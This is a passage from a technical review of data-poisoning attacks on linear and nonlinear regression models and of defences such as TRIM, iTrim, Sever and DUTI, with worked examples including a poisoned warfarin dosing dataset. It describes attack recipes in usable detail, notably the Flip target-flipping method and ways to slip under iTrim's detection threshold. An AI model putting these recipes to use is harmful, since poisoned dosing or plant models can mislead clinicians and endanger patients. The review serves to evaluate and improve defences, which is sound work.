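where $D_o$ contains the $n_o$ clean records, $D_p$ contains the $n_p$ poisoned ones and $L$ is the summed loss. If the added records look like the clean ones, the loss grows in step with the number of records and $E$ is zero. The further the added records lie from the original line, the larger $E$ becomes. The rest of the algorithm is the same kind of gradient search, and it moves only the features.

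Wen and colleagues report that their attack causes larger errors than Jagielski and colleagues' at the same poisoning rates, on the same three kinds of data plus bike-sharing records. It is not obvious why including the false records in the objective should help, because a victim does not care how badly the model fits them. In the toy data, a record with residual $e$ and leverage $h$ raises the combined loss by $e^2/(1+h)$, so for a given residual, a record with less leverage raises it more. This objective would rank (0, −2) above (2, −1), although (2, −1) does more damage to the clean predictions. Within a fixed range, though, both objectives are maximised at a corner. The new objective might also make the optimisation smoother, but that is a guess.

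*Design of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression Using Bilevel Optimization* (Suvak, Anjos and colleagues, 2021; published as a book chapter in 2026) keeps the clean-data objective but replaces the hill climb. It expresses the condition for finished training, a loss slope of zero, as a set of equations. A commercial solver then adjusts the poisoned features and the model's parameters together, subject to those equations. In a variant, the solver handles the poisoned records in batches. Both versions beat a benchmark algorithm on two datasets. The solver still guarantees only a local peak, and the attack doesn't change categorical features.

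All these methods have trouble with categorical features. A regression model usually represents a category, such as a house's neighbourhood, with one column per possible value, putting a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others. A gradient step might put a house 40% in one neighbourhood and 30% in another. Earlier attackers either rounded these values afterwards or left the columns unchanged. *Generating Poisoning Attacks Against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues, 2025) makes the choice of category part of the optimisation.

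An exact solver could handle the problem only with one poisoned record and at most two numerical and two categorical features. For anything larger, the attacker uses a shortcut that starts by optimising the numerical features. The attacker then builds two versions of each poisoned record, one with the categories that raise the prediction the most and one with those that lower it the most. The attacker keeps the version that produces the larger error, as long as it improves the attack, and refits the model before optimising the numerical features again.

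Guedes-Ayala and colleagues compared their attack with Suvak and colleagues', using 300 training records and all the features. Their attack produced a higher MSE on unseen records, by 4% to 6% on house prices, depending on the poisoning rate, and by 1% to 4% on the warfarin data. The smaller gain on warfarin seems surprising, because those data have 38 categorical features and only three numerical ones, which should give an attack on categories more to change. They conclude that their method works less well when there are few numerical features. When they weakened the ridge penalty on the house data, the advantage grew to between 11% and 31%, so the victim's choice of penalty mattered more here than the attacker's handling of categories.

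These gains are modest compared with the effect of rounding the starting targets, which tripled LASSO's error on house prices. The comparison is rough because the models and set-ups differ. But Guedes-Ayala and colleagues fix the targets at rounded values before their attack begins, and this step may already cause much of the damage.

Li and colleagues attack a single coefficient instead of the predictions. They limit the overall size of the added record, $\lVert(x_0,y_0)\rVert\le\eta$, instead of giving each value its own range. The change in the coefficient is then a ratio of two quadratic expressions. Such problems can have many local maxima, but Li and colleagues show that this one has a hidden structure that gives an exact solution without search or tuning.

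For example, if the toy model has no constant and the added record can be no farther from the origin than (2, −1), the record that lowers the slope the most is about (1.73, −1.42). It cuts the slope to 0.196, compared with 0.214 for (2, −1). The best record is still on the boundary of the allowed region, but that boundary is now a circle, so the attacker gives up some leverage for a larger residual.

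When the attacker also wants to leave the other coefficients unchanged, the exact formula no longer applies. Li and colleagues instead solve a sequence of easier problems that approximate the original, and find the best record after solving very few. For an attacker who can alter the existing feature table, they improve the two halves of the change in turn. They prove that this method settles at a point where no small adjustment helps, and report that it converges faster and more reliably than gradient steps.

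Their analysis of altered feature tables also shows that the chosen coefficient can move without limit if the attacker's budget reaches the table's smallest singular value, which measures how close the features are to being redundant. For example, two thermometers in the same vessel give nearly identical readings, so a small falsification could make them exactly redundant. Least squares can then give one an enormous positive weight and the other an enormous negative one. A ridge penalty would prevent this because it keeps the weights finite whatever the features are.

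### How close do these attacks come to the worst case?

For most of these attacks, nobody knows whether the records found are the most damaging possible. Li and colleagues' single record is provably the most damaging under their limits, and Guedes-Ayala and colleagues solved tiny examples exactly. None of the larger attacks comes with such a proof, so an attacker with full knowledge could do at least as much damage as they report.

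The most recent attempt to close the gap concerns logistic regression, a classifier that leads to a very similar problem. In *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) ran a solver four times on each of 32 problems, for up to an hour per run. They never proved that an attack was the best possible, but they did obtain upper limits. With their improved formulation, the true worst case could exceed the best attack they found by at most 4% on the most favourable problem and 78% on the least favourable. A local search usually produced a damaging attack in under a second.

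An attacker may not need to find the worst case. *The hammer and the nut* (Demontis, Biggio and Roli, 2021) describes a method that matched or beat bilevel optimisation against linear classifiers under certain conditions, with much less computing. StatP's occasional wins suggest that something similar can happen in regression. Full optimisation is probably more useful to a defender who wants a hard test than to an attacker who only needs the model to fail.

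### Why the exact gradient does not scale to large networks

Each gradient step requires inverting the matrix of second derivatives, or at least solving a system of equations built from it. The matrix has one row and one column for each parameter, so it is 276 by 276 for the house-price model. The whole attack on that model took Jagielski and colleagues about 337 seconds for ridge regression and 408 for LASSO.

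Müller and colleagues point out that the time needed to solve the system grows with the cube of the number of parameters, and that even small pretrained networks have a few million. With five million parameters, the matrix would have 25 trillion entries, which at four bytes each would take up about 100 terabytes. The attacker would have to solve such a system for each poisoned record and each step.

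More computing power would not fully solve the problem, because the derivation also assumes that training ends exactly where the slope of the loss is zero. Training a linear model does end there, to within rounding error. But engineers usually stop training a neural network well before that point, and slightly different starting parameters can lead to different final ones, so the equation behind the gradient no longer holds exactly.

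The method that Muñoz-González and colleagues published in 2017 avoids the matrix by running a limited number of training steps and tracing a poisoned record's effect back through them. This gives an approximate gradient with much less computation, but the attacker still has to know the victim's model and data.

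## Attacks made with limited knowledge

An outside attacker rarely knows the victim's model or training data, but may not need to. The most damaging records that Jagielski and colleagues found were mostly near the corners of the permitted range, with extreme feature values and a target value at the wrong extreme. An attacker can make records like these without computing gradients.

### StatP

StatP, a fast attack by Jagielski and colleagues, requires query access to the model and an estimate of the features' means and covariance. The attacker draws random feature values from a normal distribution with those parameters, then rounds each value to the nearer end of its range. Using the covariance keeps the points somewhat realistic, so a house with a large floor area will usually also have many rooms. The attacker then gets the model's prediction for each point and sets the target at the opposite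 extreme. If the model predicts 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, the false target is 0.

This attack takes about a tenth of a second on the house-price model, compared with more than five minutes for the optimised attack. The attacker doesn't need to know which regression method the victim uses.

The resulting records match the mean and covariance of the training data before rounding but often not afterwards, although Jagielski and colleagues describe them as similar to the training data in both respects. For example, a feature with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1 becomes a column of zeros and ones, with 25 times the original variance. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues point out that defences that reject extreme values can catch such records. Categorical features, which were common in the house data, are an exception because their columns already contain only zeros and ones. But rounding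 each column separately can assign a house to two neighbourhoods or to none, which a simple validity check would detect.

Müller and colleagues object that the attacker may be unable to query the model. For example, a soft sensor in a refinery sends its estimates to the control room, not the public. But an attacker with similar data could train a stand-in model and query that instead, so this objection probably doesn't rule out the attack.

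### Why StatP fails against flexible models

A more serious problem is that StatP hardly affects nonlinear models. When Müller and colleagues used it to add 10% poison, a neural network's MSE rose only from 0.051 to 0.055. Two other nonlinear methods, kernel ridge regression and support vector regression, behaved similarly.

Suppose a polymer plant nearly always runs at moderate temperature and pressure. StatP adds records in which both are at their maximum and the viscosity is implausibly low. A linear model applies the same temperature and pressure weights everywhere, so it can fit these records only by tilting the whole plane, which makes its estimates for ordinary batches less accurate. A neural network can lower its estimates near the maximum temperature and pressure without changing those for ordinary batches. The plant has hardly any true records in that region to conflict with the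 false ones.

The test data also come from the middle, so they would not reveal damage in the corner. If the plant ever ran at maximum temperature and pressure, the network's estimate could be badly wrong. Müller and colleagues' result therefore shows that StatP fails as a general attack on flexible models, but a model may still be unsafe in rare conditions.

The network in this test was also inaccurate before the attack. Its MSE of 0.051 corresponds to a typical error of about 23% of the target's range. Most models in Müller and colleagues' main experiment started from an MSE of about 0.003, or a typical error of 5 to 6%. A more accurate network would have been a better test, though the geometric argument should apply to it too.

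### Flip

Müller and colleagues designed their own attack, Flip, to prevent the network from fitting the poison separately from the honest data. Flip leaves the features of real records unchanged and falsifies only the targets, so the poisoned records have features similar to those of honest records but conflicting targets. The attacker needs some substitute data and the range of believable target values, and never queries the model.

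For each substitute record $i$ with target $y_i$, the attacker computes how far the target could move within the range from $\gamma_{\min}$ to $\gamma_{\max}$:

$$\Delta_i=\max\left(y_i-\gamma_{\min},\ \gamma_{\max}-y_i\right)$$

The attacker keeps the required number of records with the largest $\Delta_i$ and moves each target to the farther end of the believable range. If believable viscosities run from 0 to 100 and three substitute batches have viscosities of 5, 48 and 90, the targets could move by 95, 52 and 90. To poison two records, the attacker changes the 5 to 100 and the 90 to 0.

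(The published pseudocode decides which end is farther by comparing the target with half the width of the range, when it should use the midpoint. These are the same if the range starts at 0, as it does when targets are scaled from 0 to 1. With a range from 20 to 100, the pseudocode would move a target of 50 down to 20 instead of up to 100.)

Flip can do as well as an attack with full knowledge when the data are simple. In the earlier example, five records have features from −2 to 2 and targets equal to half the feature. Given those records as substitute data and a target range from −1 to 1, Flip produces (2, −1) and (−2, 1), the most damaging single records within the clean range. It does so even though the attacker never looks at the features, because in data that follow a clear trend, records with extreme targets also have extreme features and therefore high leverage.

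StatP would produce the same two records here. The attacks differ when there are many features, because StatP's corners are then combinations of values that rarely occur, while Flip takes all its features from real records.

Flip also concentrates the poison. Suppose a training set has 1,000 honest batches, 100 of which have a viscosity near 5, and the attacker adds 40 records that resemble these low-viscosity batches but have a target of 100. The poison equals only 4% of the honest data, but it makes up 29% of the records with those features. A model that minimises squared error and can't tell the two groups apart will predict their average, so its estimate for a low-viscosity batch rises from 5 to about 32. A more flexible model doesn't help much, because the false and true records have nearly the same features.

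### The test on 26 datasets

Müller and colleagues tested Flip on 26 datasets with 2 to 248 features, including the three that Jagielski and colleagues had used. The others included data on concrete strength, fuel consumption and Californian house prices. The victims used four linear regression methods (ridge, LASSO, elastic net and Huber) and the three nonlinear methods on which StatP had failed.

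In the experiments, the attacker had a random quarter of each dataset as substitute data, the victim trained its model on 60%, and the remaining 15% was kept for testing. The amount of poison rose from 0 to 10% in steps of two percentage points. These figures seem to be ratios of poisoned to clean records, so 10% would be a poisoning rate of about 9.1%. The victim, unaware of the poison, tuned each model's settings on the poisoned data.

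With 4% poison, the MSE of most methods doubled. Huber regression and support vector regression were less affected, but support vector regression's MSE still rose by about 250% with 10% poison, according to Müller's doctoral thesis, *Integrity and Correctness of Machine Learning Data* (2022).

Doubling the MSE raises the typical error by only about 41%. If the MSE goes from 0.003 to 0.006, for example, the typical error grows from 5.5% of the target's range to 7.7%. That increase could still matter a great deal in a plant with tight specifications, and it would be harder to notice than the wildly wrong predictions that the strongest optimised attacks caused.

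Flip also did more damage than StatP on nearly every dataset, but Müller and colleagues averaged that comparison over all seven methods. StatP fails on three of them, so it was bound to do badly on such an average. We therefore can't tell from the comparison which attack is better against a linear model. They also didn't run the optimised attack on the same data, so their experiments don't show how much less damage an attacker does without knowing the model.

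Optimising the poisoned records may not add very much to the damage done by a simple attack like Flip, though the evidence is indirect. Flip produces records much like the rounded starting points of Jagielski and colleagues' optimised attack. With LASSO on house prices, that attack caused more than three times as much error when it started from rounded targets as when it started from unrounded ones.

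### How good does the substitute data have to be?

Jagielski and colleagues tested limited-knowledge attacks on linear models. They built attacks on a substitute training set, used them against a model trained on the real one, and compared the resulting MSE with that of attacks built on the real data. For StatP, using the substitute made little difference, with the MSE ranging from 11.4% lower to 11% higher. This is probably because StatP relies on means and covariances, which are easy to estimate from a similar sample.

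The optimised attack was less predictable. On the house price data, switching to substitute data cut the MSE by 52% for ridge regression but raised it by 78% for LASSO. Having the wrong data should not help an attacker, so the LASSO increase is probably another sign that the gradient search often stops short of the maximum. On the loan and warfarin data, attacks built on substitute data did slightly or moderately better than those built on the original data.

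Müller and colleagues' substitute data were close to ideal because they were a random quarter of the victim's own dataset, with the same columns, units and kinds of patients or houses. They were also more than 40% as large as the training set. Someone attacking a soft sensor would more likely have data from another plant, with different instruments and feedstock.

Flip may cope with that fairly well, because it needs only believable features and a rough idea of which ones go with high or low targets. It might be harder to find out which features the victim uses. This could be a serious obstacle for an outsider attacking a private industrial model, though not for the laboratory analyst who enters the targets.

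### Two per cent of the warfarin data

An attacker targeting a warfarin dosing model wouldn't need a substitute dataset, because the real data was available online. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2018) downloaded it from a website for *Ensemble of machine learning algorithms using the stacked generalization approach*. The International Warfarin Pharmacogenetics Consortium had pooled the records of several thousand patients, including their age, weight, other medicines, relevant genes and the weekly dose that suited each of them.

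Müller and colleagues count 59 contributors to the data and suppose that one is malicious, perhaps a doctor with a grudge or someone who has bet against a drug company's shares. They therefore used Flip to add 2% poison, close to the average contributor's share of 1.7%. Ma and colleagues attribute the same data to 22 research groups, which makes the average share 4.5%, so a whole group could mount a considerably larger attack.

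The results for each regression method show the mean absolute error, which is the average gap between the predicted and correct doses in milligrams a week.

| Method | Error, clean data | Error, 2% poison | Fall in acceptable doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 8.49 | 10.99 | 22.3% |
| LASSO | 8.49 | 11.20 | 22.3% |
| Elastic net | 8.52 | 11.07 | 21.3% |
| Huber | 8.40 | 8.46 | −1.1% |
| Kernel ridge | 8.41 | 10.98 | 21.1% |
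| Neural network | 10.05 | 12.33 | 11.4% |
| Support vector | 10.85 | 12.52 | 14.1% |
| Median of the seven | 8.49 | 11.07 | 21.1% |

The original paper defines the fall of about 21% in acceptable doses, meaning those within 20% of the correct one, as the decrease in the number of patients who get such a dose. Müller's thesis instead describes it as the share of patients who no longer get one. With clean data, Ma and colleagues' linear model gave an acceptable dose to only 46% of patients, with almost the same average error as in the table. A 21% fall from there would leave about 37%, so roughly one patient in ten would lose an acceptable prediction.

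This harm is large for an attack that poisoned 2% of the data with no knowledge of the model. The optimised attack's effect on warfarin doses was much more severe, but that attack used a 20% poisoning rate and full knowledge of the model.

The averages also don't show which patients are harmed most. Most patients need fairly low doses, so the lowest targets can move farthest, and Flip changes them to the highest. The poisoned points therefore pair the genes and body weight of low-dose patients with very high doses of warfarin. The model's errors are probably largest for these patients, and in the direction of an overdose. Ma and colleagues say small changes in dose can be dangerous for that group, and their linear model already gave only 22% of it an acceptable dose.

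### Cheap but conspicuous

The attack works because the false doses are extreme, which also makes them easy to find. Müller and colleagues' version of the data has 5,528 patients, and 2% of the training set is about 66 records. Nearly all of these records have the highest allowed dose, so they would appear as a spike in a histogram.

That dose depends on where the attacker sets the top of the range. The median patient in the data takes 28 mg a week, but one takes 315 mg, and Ma and colleagues deleted that record as an outlier before training. If the top of the range was 315 mg, the 66 poisoned records would raise the average dose in the training data from about 32 mg to 37.5 mg. A least-squares model with a constant matches the average of its training targets, so its predictions would rise by about 5.5 mg on average. However, anyone who deleted the real 315 mg record as an outlier would surely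 delete the poisoned records too.

Müller and colleagues limit values to a believable range, but it is unusual for a value that has occurred once to appear 66 times. Their defence, iTrim, removed almost all of the damage in the warfarin test.

An attacker could choose a less extreme target. For a patient who needs 10 mg a week, a false dose of 80 mg is an error of 70 mg, compared with 305 mg for a false dose of 315 mg. Each record would move the model less than a quarter as far. To get the same effect, the attacker would need more than four times as many records, or nearly 9% poison, about as much as five average contributors supply. The histogram would look less strange, though a pharmacologist might still ask why so many patients with low-dose genes were taking 80 mg.

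## Defences that discard, down-weight or outvote suspect records

A histogram exposes Flip's false warfarin doses because nearly all of them are identical, but defenders can't rely on attackers being so careless. Most defences therefore look for records that fit the rest of the data badly, and discard them or reduce their influence. They usually measure fit by the residual, but they compute residuals from a model that the poison has already shifted.

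### Limiting the pull of large residuals

Huber regression keeps the squared loss for small residuals but lets the loss grow only in a straight line beyond a threshold $\delta$:

$$\rho(r)=\begin{cases} r^2/2 & \text{if } |r|\le\delta\\ \delta\,(|r|-\delta/2) & \text{if } |r|>\delta\end{cases}$$

A record with a residual of $100\delta$ then pulls on the fit no harder than one with a residual of $\delta$.

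Huber regression works well against Flip, which changes the targets of real records but keeps their features. In the example of 100 low-viscosity batches and 40 false records with a target of 100, least squares predicts about 32 instead of 5. Huber regression with a threshold of 10 caps the influence of each false record at 10, so its prediction $m$ balances the two groups when $100(m-5)=40\times10$, which gives $m=9$. The warfarin results of Müller and colleagues are consistent with this, as Huber regression was the only one of their seven methods that Flip barely affected.

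Yet in the tests by Jagielski and colleagues, Huber regression did much worse on house prices than no defence. The two results may be compatible, because the threshold limits the effect of a large residual but not that of high leverage. A record's pull on a coefficient is its capped residual multiplied by its feature value. In the toy data, whose five records have features from −2 to 2, the honest records' combined pull on the slope is at most $(2+1+0+1+2)\delta=6\delta$. One false record with a feature of 20 can pull with $20\delta$. These pulls must balance in the final fit, so the line has to pass within $0.3\delta$ of the false record, whatever its target is.

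An attacker who must stay within the range of the clean data can't use a feature value of 20. But the house data have 275 features, and a record can combine permitted values in a way that no real house does. Such a record has high leverage even though no single value looks odd.

High leverage also shrinks a record's residual. In least squares, a false record that starts with residual $e$ and leverage $h$ has a residual of $e/(1+h)$ after the model is refitted with that record included. With $h=4$, the residual falls to a fifth of its original size, which may be below the threshold.

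Weerasinghe, Erfani and colleagues (2020) provide some evidence for the leverage explanation in *Defending Regression Learners Against Poisoning Attacks*. They ran Jagielski and colleagues' optimised attack on five datasets and compared several defences, including RANSAC, which keeps fitting models to small random samples until it finds one that lies close to most of the other records. The table gives the defence gain, the percentage by which a defence lowers the average test error compared with no defence. A negative gain means the defence raised the error.

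| Data | Features | Training records per feature | Gain, Huber | Gain, RANSAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 274 | 3.1 | −100% | −53% |
| Radio transmissions (simulated) | 111 | 4.5 | −29% | −20% |
| Loans | 88 | 9.5 | −22% | −33% |
| Computer performance | 6 | 21 | 36% | 70% |
| Grid stability (simulated) | 12 | 70 | 7% | 6% |

Both methods did harm on the three datasets with many features and helped on the two with few. Leverage would produce this pattern, since average leverage in a least-squares fit rises as the number of records per feature falls. Weerasinghe and colleagues instead attribute the pattern to the noise of many features, in which poisoned records don't stand out.

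Nobody seems to have varied leverage while holding everything else constant. The two Huber results differ in more than leverage. Müller and colleagues added 2% poison to more than 3,000 warfarin records, while Jagielski and colleagues used poisoning rates of up to 20% on about 467 house records. Jagielski and colleagues also tuned Huber's threshold but don't mention tuning a penalty on its weights, so part of the harm may come from comparing it with a well-tuned ridge model. Leverage is probably the main reason the results differ, but we can't tell from these experiments how much of the difference it explains.

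RANSAC fails for a simpler reason. It works only if at least one of its random samples contains no poison, and an ordinary least-squares fit needs at least as many records as the model has parameters. If 20% of the records are poisoned, a sample of seven, enough for the computer data, contains no poison about one time in five, but a sample of 275, which the house data would need, contains none only about twice in $10^{27}$ draws.

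Jagielski and colleagues also tested RONI, a defence from spam filtering that rejects a record if adding it makes the model noticeably worse on a validation sample. RONI raised the error of ridge regression by 18%. It can miss poisoned records because each one does little damage by itself, and the validation sample may be poisoned too.

### TRIM

TRIM, the defence that Jagielski and colleagues designed, discards suspect records altogether. The defender states the number $n$ of clean records, and TRIM looks for the $n$ records that a single model can fit best:

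$$\min_{\theta,\,I}\ \mathcal L(D^I,\theta)\quad\text{where } |I|=n$$

$D^I$ is the chosen subset of the training data and $\theta$ contains the model's parameters. There are far too many subsets to try them all, so TRIM alternates between choosing records and fitting the model:

1. Fit the model to $n$ records chosen at random.
2. Compute the residual of every training record, including those left out.
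3. Keep the $n$ records with the smallest squared residuals and refit the model.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops falling.

A record that TRIM drops in one round can return in the next. Neither reselecting records nor refitting the model can raise the loss, and the number of subsets is finite, so TRIM always stops. In the experiments it took a few dozen rounds at most.

Without a penalty on the weights, this is the same objective as least trimmed squares, which statisticians have used since the 1980s to fit data with outliers. Jagielski and colleagues credit trimmed losses to robust statistics and describe their own contribution as applying them to penalised regression under attack.

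With ridge regression and LASSO, TRIM's test MSE was within 1% of the unpoisoned model's in every case except one, where it was 6.42% lower. TRIM took about 0.02 seconds on the house data. However, Jagielski and colleagues set its input for the number of poisoned records to the exact number, which a real defender wouldn't know.

Weerasinghe and colleagues found that the code listed the clean records before the poisoned ones, and that TRIM's first round used the first $n$ rows instead of a random selection, so TRIM started with exactly the clean data. The published result shows that TRIM stays at the right answer if it starts there, but not that it can reach that answer from a different start.

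When Weerasinghe and colleagues shuffled the rows, TRIM's gain was still 38% on house prices, but only 2% on loans and −32% on the radio data. Müller and colleagues also shuffled their rows, and TRIM worked well against Flip when they gave it the correct figure for the amount of poison. TRIM seems able to find conspicuous poison by itself.

### When the honest record fits worst

Residuals can mislead a defender. In the toy data, the five honest records lie exactly on a line with a slope of 0.5. If an attacker adds two copies of (2, −1), least squares fits a slope of about 0.14 and predicts −0.09 at a feature value of 2. The honest record there, (2, 1), then has a residual of 1.09, while each false one has a residual of −0.91. A defender who removes the worst-fitting record would therefore remove the honest one.

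*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) reports that in real data, too, false records that resemble one another often have a lower loss under the fitted model than honest records do.

Whether TRIM gets stuck depends on which records it starts with. Of the 21 ways to choose five of the seven toy records, nine lead TRIM to the clean line and the other 12 leave it stuck on a subset with at least one false record. A defender could run TRIM from several random starts and keep the result with the lowest loss, because only the clean subset has a loss of zero here. The toy example's poisoning rate of 29% is higher than in any of the TRIM experiments, but the example shows that TRIM can miss the best subset even when the data contain no noise.

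That matters for TRIM's main theorem, which concerns the best subset. Let $\alpha$ be the ratio of poisoned to clean records, $\theta^*$ the model fitted to the clean data $D_{tr}$, and $\hat\theta$ the model fitted to the best subset. Then some set $D'$ of $(1-\alpha)n$ clean records satisfies

$$\mathrm{MSE}(D',\hat\theta)\le\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathcal L(D_{tr},\theta^*)$$

The proof begins with the clean records, which are themselves a subset of size $n$, so the best subset has a loss no higher than theirs. At most $\alpha n$ of the records in the best subset are poisoned, which leaves at least $(1-\alpha)n$ clean ones. The squared errors of these clean records can't add up to more than the subset's total, and dividing by their number gives the bound. At a poisoning rate of 20%, $\alpha$ is 25% and the factor is 1.33.

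The theorem needs no assumption about the data or the attack, but it applies only to the global optimum, which TRIM may not find, and it covers only part of the clean data. With 100 clean records and 25 poisoned ones, it bounds the average error on a subset of 75 clean records but not the error on the other 25. If those 25 are all the batches of one polymer grade, the model could be useless for that grade.

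The error on $D'$ may well make the model look better than it is, because $D'$ consists of records that the fitted model happens to match. Jagielski and colleagues argue that this error should be close to the error on all the clean data, because both sets come from the same distribution. That would be reasonable if $D'$ were a random sample.

### Estimating how much to discard

Müller and colleagues showed how much TRIM depends on the defender's estimate of the poisoning rate. They added 4% poison to three datasets and gave TRIM estimates from 0 to 10%. TRIM left poisoned records in the data when the estimate was too low, and discarded clean records when it was too high, which made the test error rise again. The defender can't find the right value through ordinary validation, because any validation set split from the data may also contain poison.

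The iTrim defence runs TRIM with a series of estimates of the amount of poison and records the training loss each time. While poisoned records remain, discarding more data lowers the loss steeply. Once they are gone, discarding clean records lowers it only slowly. A graph of the loss therefore has a kink at the true amount of poison. iTrim picks the first estimate at which the loss differs from the previous one by less than a threshold, which is usually one step past the kink.

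In the warfarin test, iTrim reduced the median error to 8.51, almost the same as without poison. Across the 26 datasets, Müller and colleagues gave TRIM an estimated poisoning rate of 14% and let iTrim search for the rate up to 14%. iTrim did better than TRIM throughout, especially when there was little poison and TRIM discarded a lot of clean data.

The kink depends on false records having much larger residuals than honest ones. Müller and colleagues don't say when it would be absent, but their settings allow a rough calculation. They scaled targets to lie between 0 and 1, used a threshold of 0.001 for the drop in loss, and tried six estimates of the share of false records, 2.8 percentage points apart. Discarding 2.8% of the records lowers the average loss by about 0.028 times their squared residual. If that residual is below about 0.19, the drop is smaller than the threshold and iTrim stops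 at its first step. On a dose range from 0 to 315 mg a week, false doses could be off by nearly 60 mg, twice the median dose, without iTrim detecting a kink.

Müller and colleagues found that thresholds as low as 0.0001 worked about as well, which would reduce the undetectable residual to about 6% of the range. But unpoisoned data are noisy, so a very low threshold makes iTrim keep discarding good records. An attacker could also avoid a visible kink by keeping each error small, as in the stealthy attacks of Carnerero-Cano and colleagues.

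### Sever and the theory of corrupted data

Theorists have long tried to prove that a regression method works even when part of the data is corrupted, but many of their results rest on restrictive assumptions. Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that several efficient methods allow corrupted targets but require honest features. Such a proof could apply to Flip, but not to an attacker who also chooses the features. Another method allows both kinds of corruption but assumes that features follow a normal distribution, which columns of zeros and ones do not.

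Sever assumes an adversary who can inspect all the clean data and replace a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the records with anything. It uses gradients instead of residuals to find suspect records. For least squares, a record's gradient is its residual multiplied by its features, so it reflects leverage as well as fit. To move the model, false records must have large gradients that point in roughly the same direction.

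Sever fits the model as usual, finds the direction in which the gradients vary most, and scores each record by how far its gradient extends along that direction. It then removes the records that score above a random cutoff and refits the model. It repeats these steps until the variation in the gradients is no longer suspiciously large.

The defender has to supply a limit, $\sigma^2$, on how much honest gradients vary in any direction. The proof also requires enough data, and it guarantees success with a probability of at least 90%. For a loss that curves upward by at least $\xi$ in every direction, and if training finds the exact minimum, the expected loss exceeds the best possible one by at most a constant times

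$$\frac{\varepsilon\sigma^2}{\xi}$$

For a given $\sigma$ and $\xi$, the limit doesn't grow with the number of features. This is the main theoretical advance, since many earlier methods become less accurate as features are added. However, the formula contains an unspecified constant, so an engineer can't use it to calculate how wrong a particular model might be.

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested Sever on a regression problem from drug design, with 10% of the data corrupted. The test MSE with Sever was 1.42, 15% higher than the 1.23 obtained on clean data. Other defences gave test MSEs from 1.51 (23% higher than on clean data) to 2.33.

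Sever doesn't fully solve the toy problem. The genuine and false records at a feature value of 2 have the same leverage, so their scores differ only because of their residuals, and the genuine record again gets the worst score. The random cutoff helps, though, because about 69% of the time the first round of removal would discard both false records along with the genuine one, and the remaining records would still lie on the right line.

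### Clean samples, neighbours and trusted measurements

Wen and colleagues designed a defence called Proda to reduce errors more than TRIM does and to avoid TRIM's worst case, in which the number of rounds grows exponentially with the size of the training set. Proda draws many small groups of records, enough that at least one group is almost certain to be clean. It fits a model to each group, gathers the $n$ records closest to each model, and keeps the set with the smallest error. The defender must choose a group size $\gamma$ and assume a poisoning rate $\alpha$, for which Wen and colleagues suggest 20% as a worst case. The number of groups is

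$$\beta=\frac{\ln(0.00001)}{\ln\left(1-(1-\alpha)^\gamma\right)}$$

if the defender accepts a 1 in 100,000 risk that every group contains poison. Proda would solve the toy example easily, because any two honest records define the correct line.

Wen and colleagues' defence has the same weakness as RANSAC when there are many features. At a poisoning rate of 20%, 38 groups are enough for five features, with at least six records in each group. For all 275 features of the house data, the formula gives about $6\times10^{27}$ groups. Wen and colleagues tested the defence on only the first three to eight features of each dataset, citing limited computing power.

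They report that Proda matched TRIM when the groups were large enough. On house prices at a 20% poisoning rate, they give an MSE of 0.005 after the defence, compared with 0.03 for the clean data. A defence shouldn't usually cut the error to a sixth of what clean data gives. They seem to have measured the error on the records that Proda kept, which it selects for having small errors, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the model would predict the prices of new houses.

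N-LID, a defence by Weerasinghe and colleagues, weights records by how they are spread among their neighbours rather than by their residuals. It uses local intrinsic dimensionality, an estimate of how many dimensions the data occupy around a given record. If doubling the distance from a record quadruples the number of neighbours within that distance, the data there are roughly two-dimensional. N-LID divides the average estimate for a record's neighbours by the estimate for the record itself. A high ratio suggests that someone has moved the record away from the real data, so N-LID gives it less weight in training.

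The simplest version doesn't need to know the amount of poison or the type of attack. Against the attack used in the table, its gain was 67% on house prices, 12% on loans and 76% on computer performance, but about zero on the radio data. Another version, which needs examples of poisoned records, had gains of 87% on house prices and 21% on the radio data. (Weerasinghe and colleagues say that the attack raised the undefended error on house prices by 25.6%. No defence could plausibly cut the error by 87% in that case, so the figure is probably a multiple, not a percentage.)

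N-LID relies on features to detect poisoned records, which suggests it would miss the Flip attack, because Flip's false records should have ordinary neighbours. Weerasinghe and colleagues didn't test this.

All these methods assume that honest records are the more consistent group, at least in some respect. That assumption fails if the false records agree with one another and look plausible. Zhang, Zhu and Wright (2018), in *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items*, avoid it by asking the defender for a few measurements that an expert has verified. Their method, DUTI, looks for the smallest changes to the training targets that would make the resulting model agree with the trusted measurements:

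$$\min_{\delta}\ \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}c_j\,\ell(\tilde x_j,\tilde y_j,\theta)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(x_i,y_i+\delta_i,\theta)+\frac{\gamma}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\delta_i|$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on one record, $(\tilde x_j,\tilde y_j)$ are the $m$ trusted measurements, $c_j$ is the expert's confidence in each, and $\delta_i$ is the proposed correction to training target $i$. Training on the corrected targets would produce the model $\theta$. The last term, whose weight $\gamma$ is unrelated to Proda's group size, keeps most corrections at zero. DUTI is therefore a bilevel problem like the optimised attacks, except that the defender chooses the changes.

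In the toy example, one trusted measurement is enough to identify the two false targets. If an expert confirms that the true target at a feature value of 2 is 1, the smallest consistent set of corrections changes only those two targets. In a plant, an engineer could get such a measurement by sending a stored sample to a second laboratory.

DUTI gives the expert a ranked list of suspicious records, with a suggested correction for each, rather than deleting them. The expert decides how many to check. Zhang and colleagues report that it found errors effectively in toy and real data, although they simulated the errors because no public dataset recorded which labels were wrong. The published method corrects only targets. It would probably also miss an attack on a polymer grade for which the defender has no trusted measurement.

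### Outvoting the poison

Another approach leaves poisoned records in the data and limits how many models they can affect. *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, by Zayd Hammoudeh and Daniel Lowd, divides the training data into separate blocks, trains one model on each, and uses the median of their predictions. A fixed rule assigns each record to a block, so inserting or deleting one record affects only one model. The median may barely change even if that model's prediction becomes absurd.

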